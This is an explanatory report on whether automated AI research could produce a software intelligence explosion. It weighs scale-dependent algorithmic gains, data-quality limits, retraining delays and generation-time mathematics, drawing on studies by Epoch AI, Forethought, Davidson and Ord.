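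## Whether software gains depend on larger training runs and more data

A fixed stock of chips would limit both experiments and the training run that produces the next model. Some inventions help little in small training runs but enormously in large ones, so a company that already knows them gains more from them each time it trains a larger model. If most past software progress came from such scale-dependent innovations, AI systems doing research on fixed hardware couldn't match that progress even if testing ideas took no compute.

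### Which inventions made training more efficient

By an earlier statistical estimate, language models' training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind this rise. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one part at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most parts made little difference. A newer method of encoding word order made training 44% more efficient, and newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate improved efficiency by less than 5%. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four changes gives a 3.4-fold improvement, but all four together made training only 1.3 times as efficient.

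Replacing the transformer itself with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, mattered far more. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Epoch AI puts it at 6.3-fold for training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26-fold for runs of 3 × 10^16.

The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted imply that a modern transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. Their assumed budget for 2023 is 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a little over seven tenfold steps above 10^15. Seven such steps turn a sixfold advantage into one of about 2,750-fold, not far from their own figure of 3,360. That figure has three parts:

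- The switch from LSTMs to early transformers made training 352 times as efficient.
- A better balance between model size and the amount of training data added a factor of 3.7.
- All the other changes they tested added a factor of 2.6.

The first two depend on scale, and together they account for about 10.4 of the 11.7 doublings. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a budget of 10^16 operations, all these inventions would have raised efficiency only about 20-fold. Computer hardware improves more than that in ten years if it follows Moore's law.

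This makes software progress hard to measure. Suppose a company trains larger transformers every year and invents nothing. Its training efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but doesn't rise at all relative to the previous year's transformers. Estimates of r include this growth as a return to research, although it comes from buying chips.

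Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from the first version of the same research to show how large the error could be. Training efficiency doubled about every 7 months for companies that kept increasing their compute, but only about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 operations. If progress on fixed compute is half as fast, r is half as large, so the paper-based estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to about 0.95, even before any correction for experiment compute. The 13-month figure may also be too optimistic, because nearly all of that progress came from a single change, the switch to transformers.

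### How far to trust the result

The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by more than five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers well and much less time on large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes remained the main source of progress when they varied their assumptions, but their analysis left out most work on data and everything invented after 2023.

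Some of the gains they counted as independent of scale may depend on it. They assumed that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, double training efficiency at any size. Forethought cites two other estimates, of 7-fold at 10^22 operations and 20-fold at 10^20. The estimates differ on the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

Evidence from finished models is more mixed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Training compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models, whose compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period. But the compute needed for a modest score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers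 were included. Such fast progress at small scale is hard to reconcile with a 20-fold gain in a decade.

Part of the explanation may be that developers train small models on the output of large ones, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation would still help on fixed hardware, since smaller models would let the same chips run more artificial researchers, but it doesn't produce a model more capable than the best one the company could already train.

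Researchers can't yet tell from data on leading models whether software gains depend on scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated software progress from many benchmarks. They assumed that efficiency gains are the same at every scale because they had too little data to test this.

### When training compute stops growing

Most models of software progress measure capability C by effective training compute, the software level A times training compute T:

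C = A × T

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative, in which better methods are useful only if there is enough compute to exploit them:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. The table shows what happens if a company keeps T at 100 while its software keeps doubling.

| Software level A | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
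|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

The two columns match until A reaches 100. In the extreme case, capability then stays at T², or 10,000, however good the methods become. This also breaks the feedback loop, because models that no longer improve do no more research than before unless they take less compute to run. Growth in A therefore slows too.

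The unused methods would become useful as soon as the company bought more chips. If it doubled T to 200 when A was 400, capability would jump from 10,000 to 40,000. A period of automated research on fixed hardware could therefore produce little visible progress but a large stock of methods that need more compute.

Real innovations are less extreme. When compute stops growing, the transformer's advantage stays at its value for that amount of compute. A company that stopped growing its training runs at 10^26 operations, roughly the size of the largest runs in 2026, would keep all its earlier gains and get the full benefit, at that size, of any new discovery. It would lose only the extra efficiency that old inventions used to bring each year as training runs grew.

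### Would researchers find different methods?

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for why past inventions worked best at large scale. Companies expected to have far more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would use it well and had little reason to look for ones suited to a fixed budget. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers might switch to getting more out of small training runs, as some academic groups already do.

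The academic example can also support the opposite conclusion. University researchers have long had small budgets and good reasons to use them efficiently, yet Gundlach and colleagues found only modest gains at small scale. Anson Ho of Epoch AI similarly asks why, if methods that greatly improve models without more compute are easy to find, nobody has found them. But academic groups are few and small, and work with far less compute than a leading company would have even if it bought no more chips. Their record is weak evidence of what millions of artificial researchers could find at 10^26 operations.

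Forethought suggests thinking of each scale of compute as opening up a new pool of possible inventions, which researchers gradually use up if the scale stays fixed. Past progress could then make an explosion look either more or less likely than it is, because nobody knows how many useful inventions the newest pool holds. The date when AI takes over research would also matter. If training runs had grown to 10^32 operations by then, the AI systems could use methods that bring no benefit at 10^27.

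### Faster progress than earlier estimates assumed

Most estimates of r for language models assume that training efficiency triples every year. In his February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho raised his best guess to 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The new figure includes post-training, such as the training that produces reasoning models. Several recent estimates have central values between 6-fold and 20-fold a year.

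Growth of tenfold a year is a continuous rate of 2.3, and threefold is 1.1. If nothing else changed, the revision would roughly double r, raising the paper-based estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 4. But research effort probably changed too. If progress sped up because companies put much more into research, combining the new rate of progress with old counts of researchers makes the estimate of r too high.

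Scale dependence instead lowers r, because the existing estimates don't account for the part of measured progress that came from larger training runs. If it halves r, as in Forethought's example, the two corrections cancel and r returns to about 1.9. Ho and Whitfill's correction for experiment compute would then bring it back to 0.63. None of these factors is known to within a factor of two, so the agreement with the old values is partly luck.

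Ho came to think a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he had believed, but he doesn't think the compute limits are strong enough to rule one out. He estimates about a 15% chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in a year.

He also doubts that scale dependence explains all of the fast progress. If software had improved tenfold a year, it would have improved a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Models also improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute. Better data could explain both observations.

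### Better data or better algorithms?

The usual measures of algorithmic progress include gains from better training data, because they attribute to algorithms any improvement that more compute can't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that data accounts for a large part of this measured progress. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, which has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and exam-style questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. Millidge wrote that he was relying on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposed an experiment training both old and new designs on both old and new data.

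For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han chose a public model design and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 operations, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Using both gave about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the product of the two separate gains. That is slower than Ho's estimate for the whole field, but Patel and Han tested only small models and left out artificial data, expert-written examples and reinforcement learning.

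Progress from data may not need larger training runs, which is an advantage for a software intelligence explosion. Filtering out poor text seems to help most when compute is scarce. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of web text and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept only 2%. Small models did better with filtering. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text once they had trained on it for long enough, apparently because they could learn something useful even from bad pages. For one large archive of the web, Mohri and colleagues predict that not filtering could become the best choice at around 10^30 operations. That is at least a thousand times the size of today's largest runs, so better filtering would still help on today's hardware.

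However, there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a dataset, and most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same archive of web pages. Measured in doublings, data accounts for about two thirds of the improvement in their experiment. If improvements from data stopped and nothing replaced them, r would fall from an estimated 1.89 to roughly 0.65.

AI systems might be able to do the work of improving training data themselves. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that many past improvements in data came from trying a change and training a model to see whether it helped, which AI systems could do. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering data gives a one-time boost, but that the data companies use after the first stage of training is easier to keep producing and to automate. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, doubts that AI systems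 optimising a narrow score would make the kind of lucky discovery his team made while building the Tülu 3 model. They found that a small set of examples about following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning.

### When people can't supply better examples

Companies now pay experts to write problems, demonstrate solutions and build reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring). This works as long as the experts are better than the model at the task. Once AI is better than the experts at AI research, it can no longer learn how to improve from their examples.

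To argue that this would only slow an explosion, Forethought treats the amount of data, its quality and the subjects it covers separately.

More data isn't necessary, because a software improvement is by definition a way to get the same capability from less compute or less data. Researchers can also use the same dataset in many experiments. Even so, past improvements may have depended on growing datasets, especially if they worked best in large training runs. Forethought classes that problem as a shortage of compute.

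Data quality is harder to improve, because AI has to create any data that is better than the best human examples. It could spend a long time on each problem, keep the best solutions and train the next model to produce them quickly. It could also build tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. These methods use the same fixed stock of chips as everything else, so a shortage of expert data would partly become a shortage of compute.

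Gaps in training data become a problem when AI invents something new. Current models understand transformers partly because people have written millions of explanations, discussions and programs about them. A new design would have no such literature, so a model that matched human experts on transformers might fall behind those experts on a design it invented itself. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". AI could make up for the missing literature by writing a large and varied set of examples, or by becoming able to learn from fewer examples.

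Forethought expects each of these problems to make every step harder by about the same amount, which would lengthen the explosion without changing whether it accelerates. In the earlier example with an r of 1.2, the first three doublings took 100, 89 and 79 days. If poor data made each one 50% longer, they would take 150, 134 and 119 days, and progress would still speed up. In the equation for software progress, a constant slowdown lowers δ but leaves λ and β unchanged.

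The argument depends on the handicap staying constant. In the same example, the extra difficulty would need to grow by only about 12% with each doubling to cancel the acceleration. A growing handicap would raise β, and could arise if each new generation of AI needed more thinking time to produce examples better than its own work, or more effort to check them. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long, but nobody has measured how the difficulty of producing better data changes once AI exceeds human experts.

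There is some indirect evidence that the slowdown would be small. In many areas, companies already use data close to the level of the best human experts. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the human limit may matter less than it seems. Forethought considers this plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

### Coding and biology

Coding fits the argument well because an AI system can write a program, run it against tests and keep only the versions that work, producing correct examples without a human expert. If it invented a new programming language, it could write many programs in it and check them the same way. An AI company can also observe its models as they do research, find the tasks they fail at and build training tasks for those.

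AI research takes more than working code, though. Tests can show that an experiment ran correctly, but not that it was worth running. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by the AI news site Transformer, the researcher Tom Reed argues that running large clusters and coordinating dozens of research projects require knowledge that people have never written down. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, reports that a shortage of human experts limits how fast it can build good ones. AI would have to learn to do both kinds of work before an explosion or early in it. This evidence supports a delay more strongly than a permanent stop, because a company can record its own researchers and learn from how their decisions turn out.

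Biology is a harder case because a computer often can't check the answer. To find out whether a drug slows ageing, researchers have to give it to living things and wait. Transformer notes that AI might need 60 years to learn which medicines work. Computer-generated data can't replace the results of these trials unless a simulation is already accurate enough to predict them.

Forethought replies that AI wouldn't need to learn biology during the explosion. AI would first discover a more efficient way to learn that would work in many fields, much as the transformer began with text and later worked for images and sound. It could then learn each job from a small amount of real data. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the recordings would contain about 300 years of experience.

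For biology, this would probably teach AI how to plan experiments, operate equipment and interpret results, but it wouldn't reveal results that nobody has obtained yet. Four months of recordings also can't contain a complete year-long experiment, however many people make them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that AI would learn even the practical skills this way, and expects it to need enormous numbers of expert examples in every field. If he is right, AI could improve rapidly at AI research while remaining slow to learn laboratory work. That would delay new medicines, but it wouldn't interrupt the software loop, because AI doesn't need biological data to write better AI software.

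## Whether retraining each new model would stop the loop

A better training method improves only the models trained with it. The AI systems that discovered it go on doing the research, no better than before, until the company has trained a new model. Suppose artificial researchers double training efficiency in one month and the next training run takes three months. Their discovery doesn't speed up research until the end of the fourth month. If every run takes three months however good the software becomes, a company that does one run at a time can complete the loop at most four times a year.

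### How long training takes

Most leading models with known training times took about three months to train. Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. The newest entry is a smaller LG model that took 133 days to train and was released in July 2025, so the list doesn't cover the leading models of 2026. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still gave a figure of three months or more, based on 2025 data.

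Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models grew about 1.4-fold a year from 2020 to 2025. GPT-3 took only 15 days to train in 2020, but training times were similar across the four leading models listed above, which were released between 2023 and 2025.

There is an economic limit to how long a run should be. A company that starts later can use better methods and chips, but has less time before the model has to be ready. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T that finishes on a fixed date achieves effective training compute proportional to:

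T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T is 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year. These are continuous growth rates of about 1.1 and 0.3, which add up to a g of 1.4. The best length for a training run is therefore about 0.7 years, or 8.6 months. On the 2020–2025 trend, training runs would reach that length around May 2027.

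The formula also implies that companies should shorten their training runs when software improves faster. If chips stopped improving, the best length would be about 44 days if software doubled every month, and about ten days if it doubled every week. Eth and Davidson similarly argue that a company would want to finish training sooner during an explosion, because a model that took months to train would soon be out of date.

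### Spending some of the gains on shorter runs

In a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimated how much retraining would slow an explosion. He starts from N, the number of times software has to double before the pace of software progress doubles. In the simple equation for software progress, N is 1/(λ−β). His best guess for N is about 5, though he thinks it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

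He then divides AI progress into two steps, improving the software and retraining the model. Suppose the first takes 12 months and the second takes three, for a total of 15. If N is 5, five doublings of software cut the first step to six months. The whole cycle now takes nine months, which is not yet half of 15, because training still takes three. To halve the cycle, the company has to halve both steps:

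1. It uses five doublings of efficiency to train more capable models, which halve the time needed to improve the software.
2. It uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute. On the same chips, this takes half as long.

The cycle then takes 7.5 months. Training has become 64 times as efficient, but the model has improved only as much as a 32-fold gain would allow, because the company used the last doubling to train faster. So with retraining, the pace of progress doubles after N+1 doublings of software instead of N.

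The table shows how much difference this makes if the first doubling takes 30 days. Each total is the time in which infinitely many doublings would occur, according to the equation.

| N | With retraining | Total without retraining | Total with retraining | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 232 days | 275 days | 19% |
| 2 | 3 | 102 days | 145 days | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 60 days | 102 days | 71% |

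If N is 5, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last without retraining and 89% as long with it. If N is 1, the figures are 50% and 71%. Retraining slows the fastest explosions most, because training takes up a larger part of the cycle if it doesn't speed up along with the research.

Progress still accelerates in every row. If N is finite, so is N+1, so the pace keeps doubling, but each doubling of the pace takes one more doubling of software than it would without retraining. If r is 1 or less, the pace never doubles, with or without retraining. Retraining does limit how sharply progress can accelerate. Even if improving the software took no time, the pace could double at most once per doubling of software, because halving the training time takes one doubling.

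Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also finds that delay affects the speed of an explosion but not whether one begins. In Burtsev's model, an improvement speeds up research only after a delay. Whether its effects grow depends on the ratio of how much it helps later research to how much harder later progress becomes. This ratio is r in the simple equation, and the length of the delay doesn't change it.

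The delay does cap the speed. Each trip round the loop can multiply the effect of an improvement by at most r, which is about 1.39 with the values that Chan and colleagues use. If a trip takes three months, the effect takes at least six months to double. If a trip takes one month, the effect can double in just over two months. More chips or researchers can bring progress closer to this cap but can raise it only by shortening the delay.

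Davidson's analysis has no such cap because it lets training time keep shrinking. Ord instead expects training time to reach some minimum, which would end this kind of acceleration.

### A simulation with a 100-day first run

Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model. It begins just after a company has used 10^29 operations over 100 days to train an AI system that can do all AI research. Half of the compute used for that run then goes to finding better algorithms and the other half to continually retraining the system. In a second version without retraining, all the compute goes to research and every improvement takes effect immediately.

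Retraining has little effect at first because even two months of further training adds little to a 100-day run. The algorithms keep improving, and after 60 days each new operation is worth four of the original ones, but the AI system's total effective training compute is only 1.6 times its starting level. It reaches 2.5 times that level after 100 days and 13 times after 200. The model assumes that the AI systems' productivity rises by the same factor, so they find better algorithms faster and retraining becomes more effective.

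The table shows how many months pass before AI capabilities reach infinity in the equation.

| N | Without retraining | With retraining, 100-day first run | With retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not reported |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

If N is 3, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long when the first run lasts 100 days and twice as long when it lasts 30 days. Under the theoretical analysis, raising N from 3 to 4 would add only about 30%.

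The results differ mainly because the simulation starts with long training runs. Its software doubles about once a month from the beginning, roughly ten times as fast as Davidson thought software was improving in 2025. In the theoretical analysis, a company shortens its training runs as progress speeds up, so by the time progress was ten times as fast, it would have cut a 100-day run to about ten days. The simulation starts at that speed with 100-day runs.

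The simulation also gives research only half the compute when there is retraining. Davidson estimates that doubling the total amount of software research would take about 30 days with all of the compute and about 60 with half. Some of the slowdown therefore comes from research having less compute rather than from waiting for new models.

Davidson considers the simulation more realistic if full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs, and the theoretical analysis more realistic if it arrives gradually. Newer estimates change this comparison because they suggest that software already doubles about every four months, so the simulation would start at only about four times today's pace. A company that had shortened its runs to match would begin with a run of about 25 days, close to the last column of the table.

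But in Epoch AI's data, leading training runs stayed at about three months between 2023 and 2025, even as training methods improved quickly, because companies used the gains to build better models instead of shortening their runs. Automation may also advance too fast for companies to shorten runs gradually. The share of Anthropic's research that AI did independently rose from 1% to 26% in five months, which is long enough for only one or two three-month runs. If the rest were automated as quickly, companies could reach full automation while training runs still took close to 100 days.

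### Could companies train new models faster?

Both of Davidson's analyses assume that a training run with half the computation takes half the time. Past runs suggest that companies can speed up training considerably by using more and better chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that xAI trained Grok 3 with about 17 times as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-4, but finished in slightly less time. At Grok 3's average speed, GPT-4's training would have taken five to six days.

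With a fixed stock of chips, a company could still speed up a training run by moving chips to it from experiments and artificial researchers, although this would slow research. It could also connect several data centres. A model learns through a long series of updates, each of which builds on the last. Adding chips lets the company process more data in each update, but it must still make the updates in order. Davidson warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more than he estimates if companies can't spread the work over enough chips.

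Companies also have to be willing to use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Eth and Davidson give the example of a company that has a two-month run and improves its training efficiency 30-fold. It could cut the run to a third of its length, about 20 days, and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more capable. They concede that this might not work for long, because AI systems may need all the efficiency gains to keep up with increasingly difficult research.

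This trade would be less attractive if new methods worked best in large training runs. A company that shrank the run to finish sooner would lose part of the benefit, so it would need more than one doubling of efficiency to halve the training time, and retraining would add more than one doubling to N.

The simulation also assumes that AI researchers become more productive in proportion to effective training compute. After 200 days, effective compute has grown 13-fold, so they are 13 times as productive. If each doubling of effective compute instead raised productivity by 65%, they would be only about six times as productive. Retraining would then produce less extra research for the same compute.

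The theoretical analysis treats research and training as separate steps, although researchers can keep improving the software while a model trains. This overlap shortens the cycle, but the company still can't use every discovery immediately. If three-month training runs follow each other without a break, a discovery made during one run waits an average of six weeks for the next to begin and then three months for it to finish. Starting runs more often wouldn't necessarily help, because overlapping runs would have to share the chips and each would take longer.

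The simulation may be too optimistic in assuming that a company can keep adding to the training it has already done, because a new network design may require starting again. If methods had become four times as efficient, the company could repeat the 100-day run in 50 days with half of the original computing power, but it would gain nothing from the new design until the run finished. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil made a version of the model with retraining from scratch, but doesn't give its results.

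The simulation also assumes that compute is divided evenly between research and final training runs. At the two Chinese companies that Denain and Wu studied, final training runs took much less than half. A company with a similar split would have more compute for research than in the simulation, but its models would take longer to incorporate its latest methods.

### Improving a model without starting again

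Companies can improve their AI researchers without repeating pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. They can train an existing model further on selected tasks, give it better tools and instructions, or make it cheaper to run. In Davidson's version without retraining, all progress comes from improvements like these, so the explosion takes five months instead of 16 when N is 3.

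Eth and Davidson cite *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) for fivefold gains from single improvements. The paper came out before reasoning models became common. A fivefold gain is a little over two doublings of software. If software were doubling every month, a company would need three doublings, or an eightfold gain, to keep up the pace during a three-month training run. One fivefold improvement would nearly cover that period if it helped with AI research as a whole, but the company would need to find more such improvements during every later run.

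Newer releases suggest that models can improve more often than once per three-month training run. Epoch AI's index of general ability shows four successive improvements from OpenAI between December 2025 and April 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155, and the next three models raised this to 156, 159 and 162, after gaps of eight, four and seven weeks. The release dates don't show how many of the four had new pretraining, and OpenAI could have prepared several models at once.

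Other evidence also suggests that progress now depends less on pretraining. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies paused their rapid increase in the size of pretraining runs partly because they had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, including the further training that produces reasoning models. However, Eth and Davidson noted in 2025 that this further training was becoming longer and more important, although it was still far shorter than pretraining. If it eventually takes months, developers will face a long delay even if they skip a new pretraining run.

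Lower running costs increase research labour most directly. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, the price falls 1.7- to 5.5-fold in three months, less than the eightfold gain needed to keep software doubling every month. Part of the decline also comes from cheaper hardware and newly trained small models rather than from running the same model more efficiently. Millions of artificial researchers might find such savings faster than people have.

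It is unclear how much a company could improve its AI without changing the underlying model. Ord thinks an agent that repeatedly redesigned its own scaffolding would soon run out of improvements. Even large gains might not speed up progress much. If N is 5, making an existing model 100 times as useful for research would add about 6.6 doublings and raise the pace of progress about 2.5-fold. Making it ten times as useful would raise the pace about 1.6-fold. Once these gains ran out, the company would have to wait for a new model.

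Improvements to existing models could therefore keep progress going during a training run without replacing retraining entirely. Davidson thinks an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months if the first fully automated system takes three months to train. He considers a faster one much more plausible if companies have already cut training to a month or less, and possible if they can make large improvements without retraining. Ord suggests that companies report how long pretraining and later reinforcement learning each take, which could help outsiders judge whether a slower or faster explosion is more likely.

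## Research steps that cannot be shortened or split

Retraining is one of several delays between making a discovery and having better AI researchers. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the total time from an AI system to the improved successor that takes over its research. The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time between one birth, infection or fission and those it leads to.

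The standard equation for an intelligence explosion assumes that every small improvement speeds up research immediately, so it leaves out generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes. Models built this way often predict a singularity, a date at which some quantity becomes infinite. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated full automation of software research together with 5% automation in other sectors, and got a singularity within six years. Ord shows that such predictions depend heavily on the generation time.

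### A fixed generation time rules out infinity

Suppose each generation takes three months, and an AI system at software level A adds A² to that level. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 after one year, and to about 10^52 after two. However large the improvements are, the level stays finite, because only a finite number of generations can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. If the improvements took effect continuously, however, the level would become infinite after three months, when the level in the step-by-step case has only doubled.

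The effect is also large with more realistic numbers. In Chan and colleagues' example, where the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the continuous equation reaches infinity in month 19. The table compares this equation with a version in which each generation works for three months at a pace set by its level, and all its discoveries take effect at the end of those three months.

| Month | Software level, continuous feedback | Software level, three-month generations |
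|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 13 | 5.2 |
| 18 | About 1,900 | 18 |
| 24 | Infinite since month 19 | 109 |
| 36 | Infinite | About 330,000 |

Progress accelerates in both versions. With three-month generations, software improves 1.4-fold in the first generation and 19-fold in the twelfth.

Ord gets the same result if improvements arrive continuously and each takes a fixed time to affect research, which is more realistic than companies saving up their discoveries and applying them all on one day. With a three-month delay, the pace of research in the first three months depends only on AI systems that already existed, so software can't improve infinitely in that time. The same reasoning applies to every later three-month period.

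### How quickly generations would have to shorten

A singularity becomes possible if the time per generation shrinks towards zero. If the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into six months. Even if each adds only 1 to the software level, the level passes every finite number before the six months are over. This schedule would require the tenth generation to take about four hours and the thirtieth about 15 milliseconds.

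Ord takes an early example from a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the AI researchers run twice as fast afterward and need one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after. At this rate, computers would become infinitely fast after four years.

Generation times can also approach zero too slowly for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. Suppose the second generation takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on. If the first takes three months, the first ten take about nine months and the first million take about 43 months, and the total grows without limit as more generations are added. If generation n instead takes 1/n^1.01 times as long as the first, infinitely many generations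 fit into about 25 years.

A singularity therefore requires the generation times to have a finite sum and the improvements to have an infinite sum. Ord proves that greatly exceeding one requirement can't make up for narrowly missing the other. If generation times shrink as 1/n, an AI system never reaches an infinite level, even if it multiplies its level by 2^A in every generation. A system that adds only 1/n in generation n does reach an infinite level if generation times shrink as 1/n^1.01.

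### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Even with continuous feedback, progress can accelerate forever without becoming infinite on any date. Suppose software improves at a rate f(A) that depends only on its current level. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the time needed to reach infinity:

time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from today's level to ∞

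If this integral is finite, there is a singularity. The table applies the test to three cases that all start at a level of 10 and reach 100 in 12 months.

| Rate of improvement is proportional to | Months for the 1st tenfold rise | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Never |
| A × log A | 12 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 1.7 | Never |
| A^1.39 | 12 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 20 months |

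The first row shows ordinary exponential growth, and the last row has the same exponent as Chan and colleagues' example. In the middle row, the level squares every year, from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and 100 million. It eventually overtakes any exponential, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time because each squaring takes a year.

Ord describes one way that growth could accelerate without reaching infinity in finite time. If AI researchers learn a little from each other, so that each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, A, then total progress is proportional to A × log A. In a continuous model, this kind of growth occurs only under narrow conditions, because squaring the logarithm produces a singularity and a small increase in the difficulty of finding ideas ends the acceleration. But Ord considers growth of this general kind the normal case when each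 pass through the loop takes time, because any loop whose generation time stays above some minimum can accelerate without reaching infinity.

Accelerating growth therefore doesn't show that a singularity is coming. Ord imagines a measure of AI ability that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. The standard equation would suggest that the measure will become infinite at some date. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would be about 310 times its starting level after a year, and it would remain finite on every later date.

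Some measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, an AI system that makes one mistake every 100 hours has a mean time between failures of 100 hours. If it stopped making mistakes on that kind of task, this figure would become infinite, but its reliability would only have risen to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon works similarly. If so, an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR tests, and other systems could still be far more capable.

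### What sets the floor, and how fast progress could be above it

How long each round of improvement takes depends on what the AI is improving. Ord's examples range from decades for a new chipmaking technology to months for better pretraining to seconds for new scaffolding. The shortest rounds involve only a small part of what makes AI better at research. The longer ones can get much shorter, but each probably includes some steps that take a minimum amount of time. For software on fixed hardware, these steps include running experiments and training new models, since chips can do only a limited number of sequential operations per second.

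Once the generation time stops falling, growth depends on how much each generation improves the software. If each improves it by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential, at a fast but steady rate. Ord finds this plausible and describes an explosion in phases. As AI takes over research, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs from a human pace to a machine pace. It then stays there until software approaches its limits. With a fixed generation time, growth would keep accelerating only if each generation brought a larger percentage improvement than the last, as in the example with three-month generations.

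Steady progress by machines could still be extremely fast. If each generation takes a month and doubles the software level, software improves 4,096-fold in a year. Ord also points out that AI could make progress ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve. Society would then have to deal with a decade of progress every year, which would bring many of the same dangers as an intelligence explosion.

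Ord nevertheless said in a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion. The mathematics of generation time isn't enough to support that conclusion, because it rules out infinite improvement, which few researchers expect, but allows software to improve 330,000-fold in three years.

### Why research is unlike a factory

A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can produce at least twice as much, because it can do everything twice. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the progress. If two teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery is worth almost nothing. Doubling the number of researchers helps only if they can divide the work into different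 useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

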